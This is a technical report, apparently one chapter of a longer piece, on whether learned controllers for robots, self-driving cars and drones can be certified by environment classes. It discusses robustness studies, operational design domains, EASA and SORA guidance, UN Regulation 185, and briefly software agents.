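### Understanding how a controller fails

Engineers have equations for how heat speeds up ageing, so they can use twelve weeks in an oven to represent 40 years in a reactor building. They have no comparable equation for predicting how a controller will perform at midnight from its results at dusk.

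Without a theory, a tester can also misread a good result. *Colosseum V2* (2026) tested a robot-arm controller called ACT with altered instructions, including paraphrases, random words and the instruction for a different task. ACT's success rate barely changed, probably because it ignores the instruction. The test counted success at the original task, so an arm that kept doing that task when told to do another got a high score for robustness.

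Engineers can often diagnose failures after they happen. When Wang and colleagues ran their Boston controller in Singapore, the car left the road in 36.0% of runs and ran out of time in another 20.5%. In the reverse test, a controller trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and drove into oncoming traffic. A certifier can use a finding like that to separate environment classes by the side of the road people drive on.

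Certification doesn't require a full theory. An aircraft radio can pass a vibration test without anyone modelling every joint inside it. But the nuclear rule's option of combining analysis with partial test data is mostly unavailable for a learned controller, and the controller's certificate should cover only the conditions in which it has been tested.

### Whether environments have an order of severity

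A certificate for one class of environment can cover a milder class only if every controller that meets the failure limit in the harsher class also meets it in the milder one. This works for explosive gas because the physics of ignition is the same for every motor. But the difficulty of an environment for a learned controller depends partly on how far the environment differs from the controller's training data, which varies between controllers.

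A certifier who ranked the simulated towns in the CARLA driving simulator by difficulty would get opposite answers from two papers. The controller in *CORAL* (2026) learned to drive in Town05. It later succeeded on 99% of runs there and did less well in Town02. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared three controllers that had learned in Town02, and Town05, which has roads on several levels, was one of the two hardest places for all of them. The comparison is rough because the controllers and tests differ.

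The same thing happens with maps of real cities. The Boston controller with the 0.01% collision rate did worse in every Singapore district. A controller that Wang and colleagues trained on Singapore drivers succeeded on 55% of runs in Singapore and 37% in Boston.

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) found that test locations came much closer to forming an order of difficulty. They trained five driving controllers on different sets of maps and tested each on Waymo's road data and in four cities. The results depended on the test location and hardly at all on the training maps. On a safety score from 0 to 1, the five controllers' averages were within 0.018 of each other. Las Vegas was the hardest location for all of them, with a mean of 0.544, against more than 0.8 in the other cities. The controller trained only in Las Vegas had no advantage there. Controllers trained without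 a left-hand-traffic map did as well in Singapore as the one trained with one.

The training methods probably explain the difference. Wu and colleagues varied the traffic, the vehicles' handling and the scoring between episodes, so a controller could not overfit to one place. Wang and colleagues first trained a controller to imitate one city's drivers, then found that further practice in Boston improved results in Singapore much less than practice on Singapore's own map. Environments may therefore have an order of severity for controllers trained on varied conditions.

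This order is still weaker than the order of gas zones. All five controllers came from one training method, and the simulator gave them the exact position of everything around them, so rain or glare on a camera could not affect them. The order also depended on the measure. When Wu and colleagues scored how closely the driving resembled real traffic, Boston came last instead of Las Vegas, largely because of errors in the converted maps.

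#### Order along a single scale

An order is more plausible when only one condition changes. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) measured the success of four robot-arm controllers under increasing visual disturbance, with 600 simulated runs for each figure:

| Controller | No disturbance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
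| OpenVLA | 76.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| OFT | 67.3% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 32.0% | 1.3% |
| UniVLA | 96.2% | 95.7% | 69.7% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 56.7% | 0.7% |

From level 1 upwards, each increase in disturbance made every controller perform worse. But OpenVLA did better at level 1 than with no disturbance, by a margin unlikely to be chance. If the limit were one failure in five, OpenVLA would pass at level 1 and fail in undisturbed conditions. A certifier who assumed that passing the harder test covered the easier case would wrongly approve it for undisturbed conditions. Testing both ends of the scale would catch this particular error.

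Some conditions seem to be hard for every controller. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), blocking part of the view was the most damaging disturbance on average, and seven controllers kept only 23% to 44% of their undisturbed success rate. Other disturbances affected some of the seven far more than others. Such differences are compatible with an ordered scale as long as increasing a disturbance never improves any controller's performance. In *Colosseum V2*, for example, the π0.5 controller got steadily worse as its instructions moved further from those in its training data, with success falling by 64% for a paraphrase and 91% for random words. ACT's results stayed flat, which is also consistent with the order.

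### Predicting performance in one environment from another

Even if environments have no fixed order, the controller that performs better in one might also perform better in another. A certifier could then use results from covered yards to decide which controllers are worth testing in open yards.

The best-known evidence for this comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data. But when they plotted one accuracy against the other, on scales stretched near 0% and 100%, in many cases the points fell almost on a straight line, so the drop was predictable. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on a re-collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.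 It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years, and 0.975 for the task closest to robotics, estimating the orientation of household objects.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one task, models had to detect tumours in tissue samples. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the training hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate on samples from a new hospital.

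Later work found that an average can hide more of these exceptions. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied 1,800 models that read chest X-rays. Models that were more accurate on the original data also tended to be more accurate across all 71,433 images from a new hospital system, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 of those images, models that did better on the original data tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60. The researchers searched for a subset with this property, so finding one is less surprising. However, they chose it using one group of models and checked it on others, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the straight lines appear because the usual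 test sets leave out the harmful kinds of shift.

These models are classifiers, whereas a controller's errors affect its later inputs. There is less evidence from robotics, and it is more mixed. In the table above, UniVLA beats OFT by 29 percentage points without disturbance and loses by 21 at level 3, yet π0.5 leads at every level up to the third. *LIBERO-MOR* found a smaller reversal: CogACT succeeded less often than AVA-VLA in clean conditions (94% against 95%) and more often in disturbed ones (58% against 50%). Sensor noise also changed the ranking of controllers in tests by GS and colleagues.

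The relation is stronger when one environment is a copy of the other. *PolaRiS* (2025) built simulated versions of six real scenes and ran controllers in both, with 20 real runs per controller in each scene. Results in the simulated scenes ranked the controllers accurately. Some of the tightest lines that Miller and colleagues found were also between a collection of photographs and a deliberate re-creation of it. Such evidence helps a certifier replace real trials with simulated ones within a class, but helps little in moving from one class to another. A class certificate also has to state a failure rate, which a ranking does not provide.

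### Zones or separate categories

This evidence favours the separate categories of environmental qualification over the single ladder of gas zones. A controller's certificate would have an entry for each condition, such as light, rain, floor surface and crowding, with an X for any condition nobody had tested. A milder level within an entry would count as covered only if tests on that controller supported it. The invented robot could then have a good entry for darkness and an X for rain, and nobody would need to decide which condition is harsher.

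Testing each condition separately can miss interactions between them. If a controller succeeds 95% of the time under each of six disturbances, and the failures are unrelated, it should succeed about 74% of the time under all six together (0.95⁶). The true figure could be higher if the same situations cause failures under each disturbance, or lower if the disturbances make each other worse.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, checked this with six robot-arm controllers. They prepared 400 simulated starting situations, tried each one under six disturbances separately (camera position, lighting, starting pose, sensor noise, imprecise movement and reworded instructions), then applied all six at once. They did this at three levels of severity and counted two kinds of surprise:

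- an emergent failure, where the controller coped with each disturbance alone but failed with all six
- a compensated success, where it failed under at least one disturbance alone but succeeded with all six

In the most affected case, 34.5% of the situations produced one or the other. At the mildest level, three quarters of the VLA-JEPA controller's failures under combined disturbance were emergent. A certificate based on separate tests would not have revealed them. Repeating the trials changed the rates by only a few percentage points, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the result.

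The two kinds of surprise can also cancel out. In one case where the difference between them was too small to detect, 29% of situations still had a different outcome. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) repeated 80 simulated runs of household tasks with the camera slightly turned and found the same on a smaller scale. Four successes became failures and four failures became successes, so the success rate did not change. An unchanged rate is good enough for a site with the same mix of situations as the test, but a site with more of the newly failing situations would have a higher failure rate.

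Separate categories therefore fit best in a modified form. The entries describe the limits of a class, and the tester runs the controller in the combinations of conditions that occur within those limits, instead of testing each condition separately and adding up the results.

### How a controller changes its own inputs

Most electrical equipment doesn't affect the class of its surroundings, though some does, such as lead-acid batteries, which give off hydrogen while charging. But a controller's actions partly determine what it encounters next. If a robot steers slightly too far left, its next camera image is taken from too far left. If the controller learned by imitation, the human drivers in its training data may never have been in that position, so its next action is likely to be worse. Wang and colleagues note that such compounding errors dominate when there is little training data.

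In their notation, a controller π that starts from a scenario ξ produces a run drawn from the distribution q_π(τ | ξ), where τ is the path it takes. The subscript means that two controllers can start in the same place and meet different inputs. The shares of situations in the failure-rate sum then depend on the controller as well as on the site:

λ(π) = w₁(π)f₁(π) + w₂(π)f₂(π) + … + wₙ(π)fₙ(π)

A controller-induced shift is a change in the input distribution caused by the controller. Suppose the invented robot meets a crowded doorway on 1% of its trips in covered yards. It fails on 1% of those trips and on 0.01% of the others, which gives its overall failure rate of about 0.02%. The manufacturer then releases a slower version that handles each situation as well as before. The slower robot more often arrives when workers are changing shifts, so it now meets a crowd on 10% of its trips. Its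 overall failure rate rises to 0.109%, above the limit of 0.1%, although the roof, layout and workforce of the yard are the same.

If the tester lets the controller drive instead of checking its answers to recorded images, the test includes the inputs that the controller's own actions produce. The reactions of other people are harder to include. In the safety test by Wu and colleagues, the other vehicles repeated recorded movements, so they could not react to the controller. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, copies of the controller drove every moving vehicle. On real streets, other drivers react to the controller but are not copies of it, and they may learn over months that a cautious robot car always gives way.

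Certifiers can limit the problem by defining classes by features a controller cannot change, such as a roof or the width of a passage, and by capping the number of machines at a site. A cap matters where many controllers act on the same system, as in the power grid study described in the section on testing.

### Retraining and the certified version

Software can be copied exactly, so two copies of a frozen controller are more alike than any two motors. A controller therefore meets the last of the five conditions better than hardware does, as long as it stays frozen.

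Developers do change learned controllers, however, and a small update can have wide effects. An engineer who replaces a seal in a sensor can usually show that the circuit board still works. But retraining may adjust every number in a neural network, so new data on rain can alter how a robot behaves in the dry. Jiang and Yang's results during training fell by ten percentage points between one saved version and another. After retraining, a certifier cannot reliably tell which of the old results still apply.

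Some controllers use test-time adaptation, which means they adjust themselves to the data they receive in use. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, this reduced the Boston controller's collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25% in one Singapore district, from 0.10% to 0.06% in another and from 0.51% to 0.47% in the third. Freezing the controller to keep its certificate valid would lose those improvements. One answer is to certify and test the controller and its adaptation procedure together, and to reset the controller at the start of each trip so that it never drifts further than it did in the tests.

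For ordinary updates, the certificate can name a version and lapse when the version changes. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend that engineers version the written specifications of a learned component and update them along with the model, its training data and the conditions of use. Recertifying every version would be expensive for a manufacturer that releases monthly updates. Simulated copies of test sites could lower the cost, if someone has checked them against the real sites.

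### Three alternatives to classes

A certifier could issue a single certificate, approving only controllers that meet the limit in the worst conditions they might encounter, just as a motor manufacturer can certify to the highest grade and sell the product for any zone. This is better than a set of classes when a machine crosses between environments on most of its trips, or when nobody can be trusted to classify the sites. It also removes the risk of putting a robot in the wrong class of environment, since there is only one.

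Certifying for the worst case is also hard. Without a common order of severity, the worst conditions differ between controllers, and the tester has to search for them each time. A mathematical proof would avoid the search, but according to Zheng and colleagues, such methods face severe difficulties when engineers apply them directly to the large models that robots increasingly use. Jiang and Yang do not attempt the worst case. A worst-case rule can even make mild sites less safe. In tests by GS and colleagues, the controller that did best with noisy sensors failed about four times as often in clean conditions as the best controller there. Under a worst-case rule, a buyer with a clean site might have to choose it. The invented robot would get no certificate, so covered yards would lose a machine that fails there at a fifth of the permitted rate.

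In single-site approval, the certifier tests the controller where it will work, with that site's own mix of situations. The same logic applies to the gradual, city-by-city expansion of self-driving cars that Wang and colleagues describe. Single-site approval suits a small number of large, unusual sites, each of which would be the only member of its class. It also avoids grouping districts that share a label but have very different collision rates.

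Approving each site separately takes more testing as the number of sites grows. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trips without a failure. Testing 500 yards separately would therefore take 1.5 million trips, while testing two classes of yard would take 6,000, plus the work of classifying the yards. Site approval also requires defining conditions, because a yard approved in summer may be icy in January.

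**Assurance renewed from operating data.** An operator could start with a provisional approval and update it as trips accumulate. Jiang and Yang's rule would work for this, although they applied it to simulated landings. After each batch of trials, the tester calculates the probability that the controller's true success rate meets the requirement. The tester approves the controller if this probability is above an upper threshold, rejects it if it is below a lower one, and otherwise runs more trials. The rule accounts for the number of trials, so 200 successes out of 200 give far more confidence than 10 out of 10, even though both success rates are 100%.

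Gathering evidence during deployment has an advantage over fixed classes when conditions drift in ways nobody listed, because the data come from the real inputs, including any shift the controller causes. It is suitable only if failures do little harm and operators report them honestly. It therefore suits a robot that might drop parcels but not one that might injure people, because people would have to be hurt before the evidence showed it was unsafe.

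Updates also limit how much data a yard can collect on one version of the controller. A yard with 10,000 trips a year needs more than three months to record 3,000, so it never reaches that number if the manufacturer retrains the controller every month. The operator could pool data from several yards, but only if their inputs are similar enough for one failure rate to describe them all. Deciding which yards are similar enough requires environment classes.

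## Defining the environment classes

The closest existing concept to an environment class is the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions in which developers intend an automated system to work. A manufacturer writes an ODD for one product, but an environment class has to apply to many, so that a site operator can classify a yard once and then buy any robot certified for that class.

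Standards and laws now call for ODDs, but *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), which maps the research on them, reports few established methods for producing one. A certifier can still assemble a procedure from existing practice:

1. List the conditions that change the failure rate.
2. Divide each condition into ranges.
3. Exclude combinations that can't occur or that operators will not allow.
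4. Merge the remaining combinations where the controller behaves alike.
5. Write boundaries that a site operator can check.

### Listing the conditions

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a checklist of conditions for automated road vehicles. It sorts them under three headings, which also work for the invented delivery robot:

| Heading in ISO 34503 | Examples on a road | Examples in a yard |
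|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type, junctions, tunnels, roadworks | Roof, floor surface, width of passages |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, light, radio connection | Rain, light, wireless coverage |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic, the vehicle's own speed | Forklifts, people on foot, the robot's own speed |

The headings are now used beyond roads. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a thesis on aviation, bases its tables of conditions on the standard. A checklist makes engineers less likely to forget a condition such as fog, but they can only find out whether fog affects a particular controller by testing it.

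In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to list the operating conditions for the whole system, called the operational domain (OD), and separately those for the learned component inside it, called the ODD. The robot's OD might require at least 20 lux of light at floor level. The ODD for the neural network that reads its camera would add ranges for the brightness, contrast and blur of the images. The developer traces each item in the ODD to the corresponding item in the OD, if there is one, and experts on the system and on the component review the ranges and the links.

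The ranges in the two lists can differ. If the network is reliable only above 50 lux, its ODD is narrower than the OD, and between 20 and 50 lux the robot has to use another sensor or stop. Occasionally the ODD is wider, because training on more extreme conditions can improve performance in ordinary ones. EASA does not prescribe a format for the lists, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a table format and a process for filling it in.

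Environment classes need the same separation between OD and ODD. A yard manager can measure the light at floor level but not the blur in the robot's images, so class boundaries should be defined in OD terms. The tester then has to confirm that the network stays within its ODD in a yard within those boundaries.

EASA's 2024 guidance excludes reinforcement learning and any model that keeps learning in use, so it does not cover many of the controllers discussed so far. EASA (2026) has proposed a new issue of the guidance that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

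### Ranges and impossible combinations

If each condition is divided into a few ranges, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with five ranges each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A robot that spent ten minutes in each would need about 186 years to visit them all.

Many cells can be excluded. Suppose the certifier describes yards by cover (roofed or open), weather (dry, rain or snow), light (daylight, lamps or darkness) and people (few or many), which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 cells. Rain and snow don't fall under a sound roof, which removes 12. If operators agree not to run robots in unlit yards at night, that removes another 8, leaving 16. Because this second exclusion depends on the operators, the certificate must state the ban on unlit running as a condition of use.

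EASA allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. For example, a class might allow the robot to travel at up to 2 metres per second in daylight but only 1 metre per second under lamps.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, worked through the exclusions for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided its five inputs into bands, then reduced two of the inputs to a single band:

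| Input | Range | Bands at first | Bands kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height difference | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 feet a minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±3,200 feet a minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 possible values | 9 | 1 |
| Total cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

They then used physics to exclude more. Their scenarios count a conflict when the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically. If the other aircraft flies level, the height difference can close by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. With τ seconds left, a conflict is therefore only possible from a height difference of at most

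h = 100 + 53.3τ feet

With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, and the test plan can omit any larger difference. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit reaches the edge of the grid at 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. The researchers also removed cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells, 60% fewer than before.

The physical limit is a sound reason for leaving cells out, but it accounts for little of the reduction. Physics and the moving-apart rule together cut the grid by a factor of 2.5, whereas reducing two inputs to one band each cut it by a factor of 288. Stefani and colleagues dropped one of those inputs, the previous advice, because it doesn't describe where the aircraft are, but the controller still receives it and might respond badly to one of its nine values. The other simplification is valid only while the second aircraft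 flies level. If the second aircraft can climb and descend as fast as the first, the height difference can close twice as quickly, and many of the excluded cells become dangerous again. A class based on the smaller grid would therefore have to require that the second aircraft fly level.

### Measuring how much of a class the tests cover

EASA expects test data to be complete, meaning they cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative, meaning they match the mix of conditions expected in use.

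Stefani and colleagues measure completeness as the share of cells that contain at least one test. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier projects fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.6%. Those projects had not aimed for coverage, so the low figure is unsurprising, but it shows that a data set's size is a poor guide to its coverage. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

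A cell is covered once somebody has tried the controller in it, but the controller may still fail there. Showing that the controller meets a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 in all 76,416 cells would take about 229 million trials, at about 3,000 failure-free trials per cell.

Covering every pair of levels takes fewer trials than covering every full combination. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. Each trial covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover them all. But those trials can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet floor and a crowd. Sawada and Kasahara's robot arms often failed under six disturbances together after coping with each one separately, and nobody knows how many of those failures testing pairs would have caught.

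Testers can also concentrate on the cells where failure is most dangerous. *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (2026) does this for drones in underground mines, where it describes exhaustive testing as practically impossible. This approach is good for finding faults, but the fraction of trials that fail is not the failure rate for the class, because the test deliberately overrepresents hard cases.

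For representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the test data with a target distribution for each condition. Engineers take the target from real-world records if they have any, otherwise from a trusted simulation, then from a physical assumption, and as a last resort from expert judgement. They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ:

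D = P₁ ln(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ ln(P₂/Q₂) + … + Pₙ ln(Pₙ/Qₙ)

For each level of the condition, P is the target share and Q is the share in the tests. If the tests miss a level, the method sets Q to one in a million, because the result would otherwise be infinite. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating a result below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, below 0.30 as moderate, below 0.50 as poor, and anything higher as a fail. These thresholds are engineering suggestions, not EASA limits.

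Suppose a class of yards has 60% of its trips in daylight, 20% at dusk and 20% after dark:

| Invented test mix (day, dusk, dark) | Divergence | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.10 | Good |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.31 | Poor |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 4.6 | Fail |

A good score can still hide a large error in the estimated failure rate. For example, a hypothetical controller might fail on 0.01% of trips by day or at dusk and on 0.4% after dark. Its true failure rate in this class would be 0.088%, but the first test mix would give 0.049%, little more than half. This happens because the divergence treats all levels alike, but the failure rate depends mostly on the hardest ones. Testers can correct for this by recording results separately for each level and re-weighting them.

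The comparison also covers only one condition at a time, so a test could include the right amount of dusk and the right amount of rain but never rain at dusk. Stefani and colleagues leave such combinations to the completeness check, which comes second in their procedure. The two checks conflict somewhat, because adding trials to fill rare cells makes those cells too common in the data. The simplest solution is to estimate the failure rate from one set of tests, sampled in the proportions expected in use, and to look for faults with a second set that fills the gaps.

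Experts still have to judge whether data are complete and representative, because no formula has replaced their judgement. *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), identified more than fifteen factors that affect these two properties. The project tried a range of methods on tables, images and speech. None measured the two properties cleanly, and all needed careful analysis by experts.

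### Merging cells into classes

The certifier now has to decide how many classes to make from the remaining cells. The failure-rate sum is a weighted average of the cells' failure rates, so it can never be higher than the highest of them. The certifier can therefore safely merge cells if a controller meets the limit in every one, because the controller will also meet the limit in the merged class, whatever the mix of conditions at a particular site.

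If one cell exceeds the limit, the class is safe only as long as that cell is rare. The invented robot's crowded doorway is such a cell. With a share c of trips through crowds, the robot's failure rate in covered yards is

λ = 0.01% × (1 − c) + 1% × c

The rate reaches the limit of 0.1% when c is about 9%. The class definition could therefore cap crowded trips at 5% of all trips, which would keep the rate below 0.06%. Gas zone definitions already use frequency in this way, whereas a typical ODD gives only ranges. The cap limits only the site's average rate, so the people in the doorway still face ten times the limit. To protect them, a certifier has to exclude the hours when shifts change.

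#### Few broad classes or many narrow ones

If a class is too broad, the certifier may also keep a useful machine out of places where it would be safe. The hypothetical robot gets no certificate for open yards. Suppose its failure rate there is 0.05% in dry weather (70% of trips) and 2.55% in wet weather (30%), which gives 0.8% overall. If the certifier splits the class by weather, the robot can qualify for open yards in dry weather.

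After the split, the manufacturer has to test a second class, which takes at least another 3,000 trips, and the operator has to stop the robot when it rains. Each new boundary also adds a chance that someone will misjudge it. Splitting a class is therefore worthwhile when one part would pass and the other would fail, or when the mix between them varies a lot from site to site. If both parts would pass comfortably, the split adds work without changing any decision.

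#### Physical conditions or measured performance

A certifier could define environment classes by physical conditions, such as rain and light, or by measured performance, grouping cells where the controller has similar failure rates. Performance gives the better grouping for one controller, but other controllers may need a different one. SmolVLA, for example, was much more sensitive to lighting than six other models, so classes based on its failure rates would divide the others' results in the wrong places. Retraining a controller could also make its classes out of date.

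Measuring performance finely enough is difficult too. A tester needs about 47,000 trips in each cell to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% at the 5% significance level. Data on that scale usually come only from simulation.

A workable compromise is to define one common set of fairly narrow cells by physical conditions and list on each certificate the cells it covers. A robot that copes with rain would have more cells on its certificate than one that doesn't, and the yard manager could use the same description of the yard for both. The certifier would still use measured performance to revise the common set, for instance if several controllers fail in the same part of a cell.

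### Boundaries that a site operator can check

A yard manager can use a light meter to check for "at least 50 lux at floor level along the whole route", but has no clear way to check for "adequate lighting". The word "covered" also needs a precise definition, because a canopy with open sides keeps off falling rain but not wind-driven rain. The definition might require a roof over the whole route and walls on at least three sides.

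Each boundary should be a little inside the tested range. If the tests went down to 40 lux, a limit of 50 leaves some room for a badly calibrated meter or a failing lamp. The definition also has to specify whether conditions it doesn't mention are in the class. It's safer to exclude unusual ones until somebody has tested them. Otherwise, a smoky yard could be in the class merely because nobody thought of smoke.

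#### Deriving boundaries from data

In complicated environments, experts may not know where the boundaries are. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive them from records of operation:

1. Engineers label each record as inside or outside the intended conditions, and set some of the inside ones aside.
2. The program removes near-duplicates and treats each remaining inside record as a point in a space with one axis per condition.
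3. It centres a kernel on each point. This is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Points with close neighbours get wider kernels than isolated ones.
4. It combines the kernels into a score between 0 and 1 for any set of conditions x.
5. If a known outside record scores too high, the program narrows the kernel that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until every outside record scores low enough.
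6. It uses the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold that should wrongly exclude only a chosen share of inside conditions, such as 10%.

With αᵢ(x) as the value of kernel i, the formula for the score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x))

If two kernels have values of 0.6 and 0.5 at some point and the rest are near zero, the score there is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Several nearby records therefore give a higher score together than any one of them would alone.

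Christensen and colleagues tried this on collision-avoidance data for which they already knew the true ODD. With 622,110 points for the vertical system, more than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. Accepting every condition would have been right 79% of the time. But at the threshold chosen for a 10% budget, the method accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the true ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal system. The records did not cover large parts of the true ODD, and the 10% budget applies only to conditions that resemble the records.

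The usual alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. The researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's data and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The hull accepted 54.7% of them and the kernels accepted 4.2%. The kernels' rate fell to 0.55% when the program also received examples from that region labelled as outside. A hull around yard data could include a combination of speed and darkness that no robot had tried.

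The method finds where records are dense, but operation there may be unsafe. If robots regularly clip a doorpost, the doorway produces plenty of records, and the method will include it in the class unless someone labels those records as outside. Christensen and colleagues recognise this and recommend their method as a supplement to expert judgement. They did not test it on data that had shifted between development and use.

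A yard manager could not check a boundary made of 622,110 kernels with a light meter. The score is better suited to a runtime monitor, which a computer evaluates during operation. To define the written class, engineers can use the score to find gaps in the data and then choose simple limits that avoid them.

### Setting the limit by the harm a failure could do

The classes so far describe how hard an environment is for the controller. Drone regulators also grade the harm a failure could do there. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The operator completes it for a planned flight and submits the result to the aviation authority.

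The first grade is the ground risk class. In version 2.5, from 2024, the operator looks it up from the drone's size and speed and the population density below. A drone less than a metre across, flying at up to 25 metres per second, scores 3 over land with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre and 5 over a suburb with up to 5,000. Measures that protect people, such as a parachute, can lower the score.

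The second grade, the air risk class, reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. It runs from ARC-a, where this is very unlikely, to ARC-d, for places such as the surroundings of a busy airport. The two grades together give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level):

| Final ground risk class | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
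| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Low-level flight over farmland is typically ARC-b, and over a town ARC-c. The small drone therefore needs SAIL II over the farm and SAIL IV over the suburb. A higher SAIL requires stronger evidence on a list of safety objectives, such as the drone's design and the crew's training. For some objectives, the operator's own declaration is enough at low SAILs, but an independent party must check the evidence at high ones. SORA's underlying calculations treat each step in SAIL as a tenfold reduction in how often the operator may lose control, so the operator may lose control only a hundredth as often over the suburb as over the farm.

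A certifier of ground robots could borrow this approach by giving each class its own failure limit. The limit might be 1 failure in 100 trips for a fenced yard where nobody walks, and 1 in 100,000 for a yard beside a school. SORA's two grades would not be enough on their own, since they don't indicate whether a controller can cope with rain or glare. SORA handles weather through one of its safety objectives, which requires the operator to define measurable environmental limits and stay within them.

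### The UN regulation on automated driving

A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, which the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation 185, applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

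The regulation follows the operational design domain (ODD) approach, in which each manufacturer defines the operating conditions for its own system. It has no common set of environment classes. Under guidelines that the same forum published in 2024, while the regulation was being prepared, manufacturers should describe those conditions in measurable or verifiable terms. The driving system should recognise whether the conditions are met and should not activate if they aren't.

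Manufacturers then have to justify the system in a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes a session report in which a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks. The draft guidance explains several parts of the rules, including ODDs, with examples.

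UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver. The regulation sets this standard everywhere, but the level of safety it requires depends partly on the environment, because even a competent driver has more accidents on an icy road than on a dry one.

Letting each manufacturer define its own operational design domain (ODD) suits a few large companies that know exactly where their cars will drive. The approving authority can examine each ODD in detail, and the manufacturer can extend it as evidence accumulates. This arrangement is less convenient for site owners. Two manufacturers may classify the same streets differently, one by rainfall and the other by visibility, so a depot owner comparing their vehicles has to check the depot against each ODD separately. With common classes, the owner would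 have to check the depot only once.

### Classes for software agents

A software agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by using other software, such as email, a web browser or a payment system. Its environment consists of the tasks people give it, the tools it can use, the users who instruct it and the permissions it holds. It does not include physical conditions such as light and rain, which don't affect the agent.

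Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, extend the ODD to agents, including those that direct robots. Their ODD has five dimensions:

- the physical layout
- what the sensors can perceive
- context, such as the time of day and who is present
- governance, meaning who may authorise what
- social norms, such as privacy

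Within the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools and actions it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on people in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dim but still within the ODD, so the robot may use it at limited speed. The paper argues for a design and reports no experiment on whether an agent's failure rate would be stable within an ODD.

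There is some evidence that the definition of an environment class should include the tools available to the agent. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which sixteen popular agents scored 68.4% for content safety and 30.4% for behavioural safety. A certifier who tested only what an agent writes could therefore badly misjudge how safely it acts when given tools.

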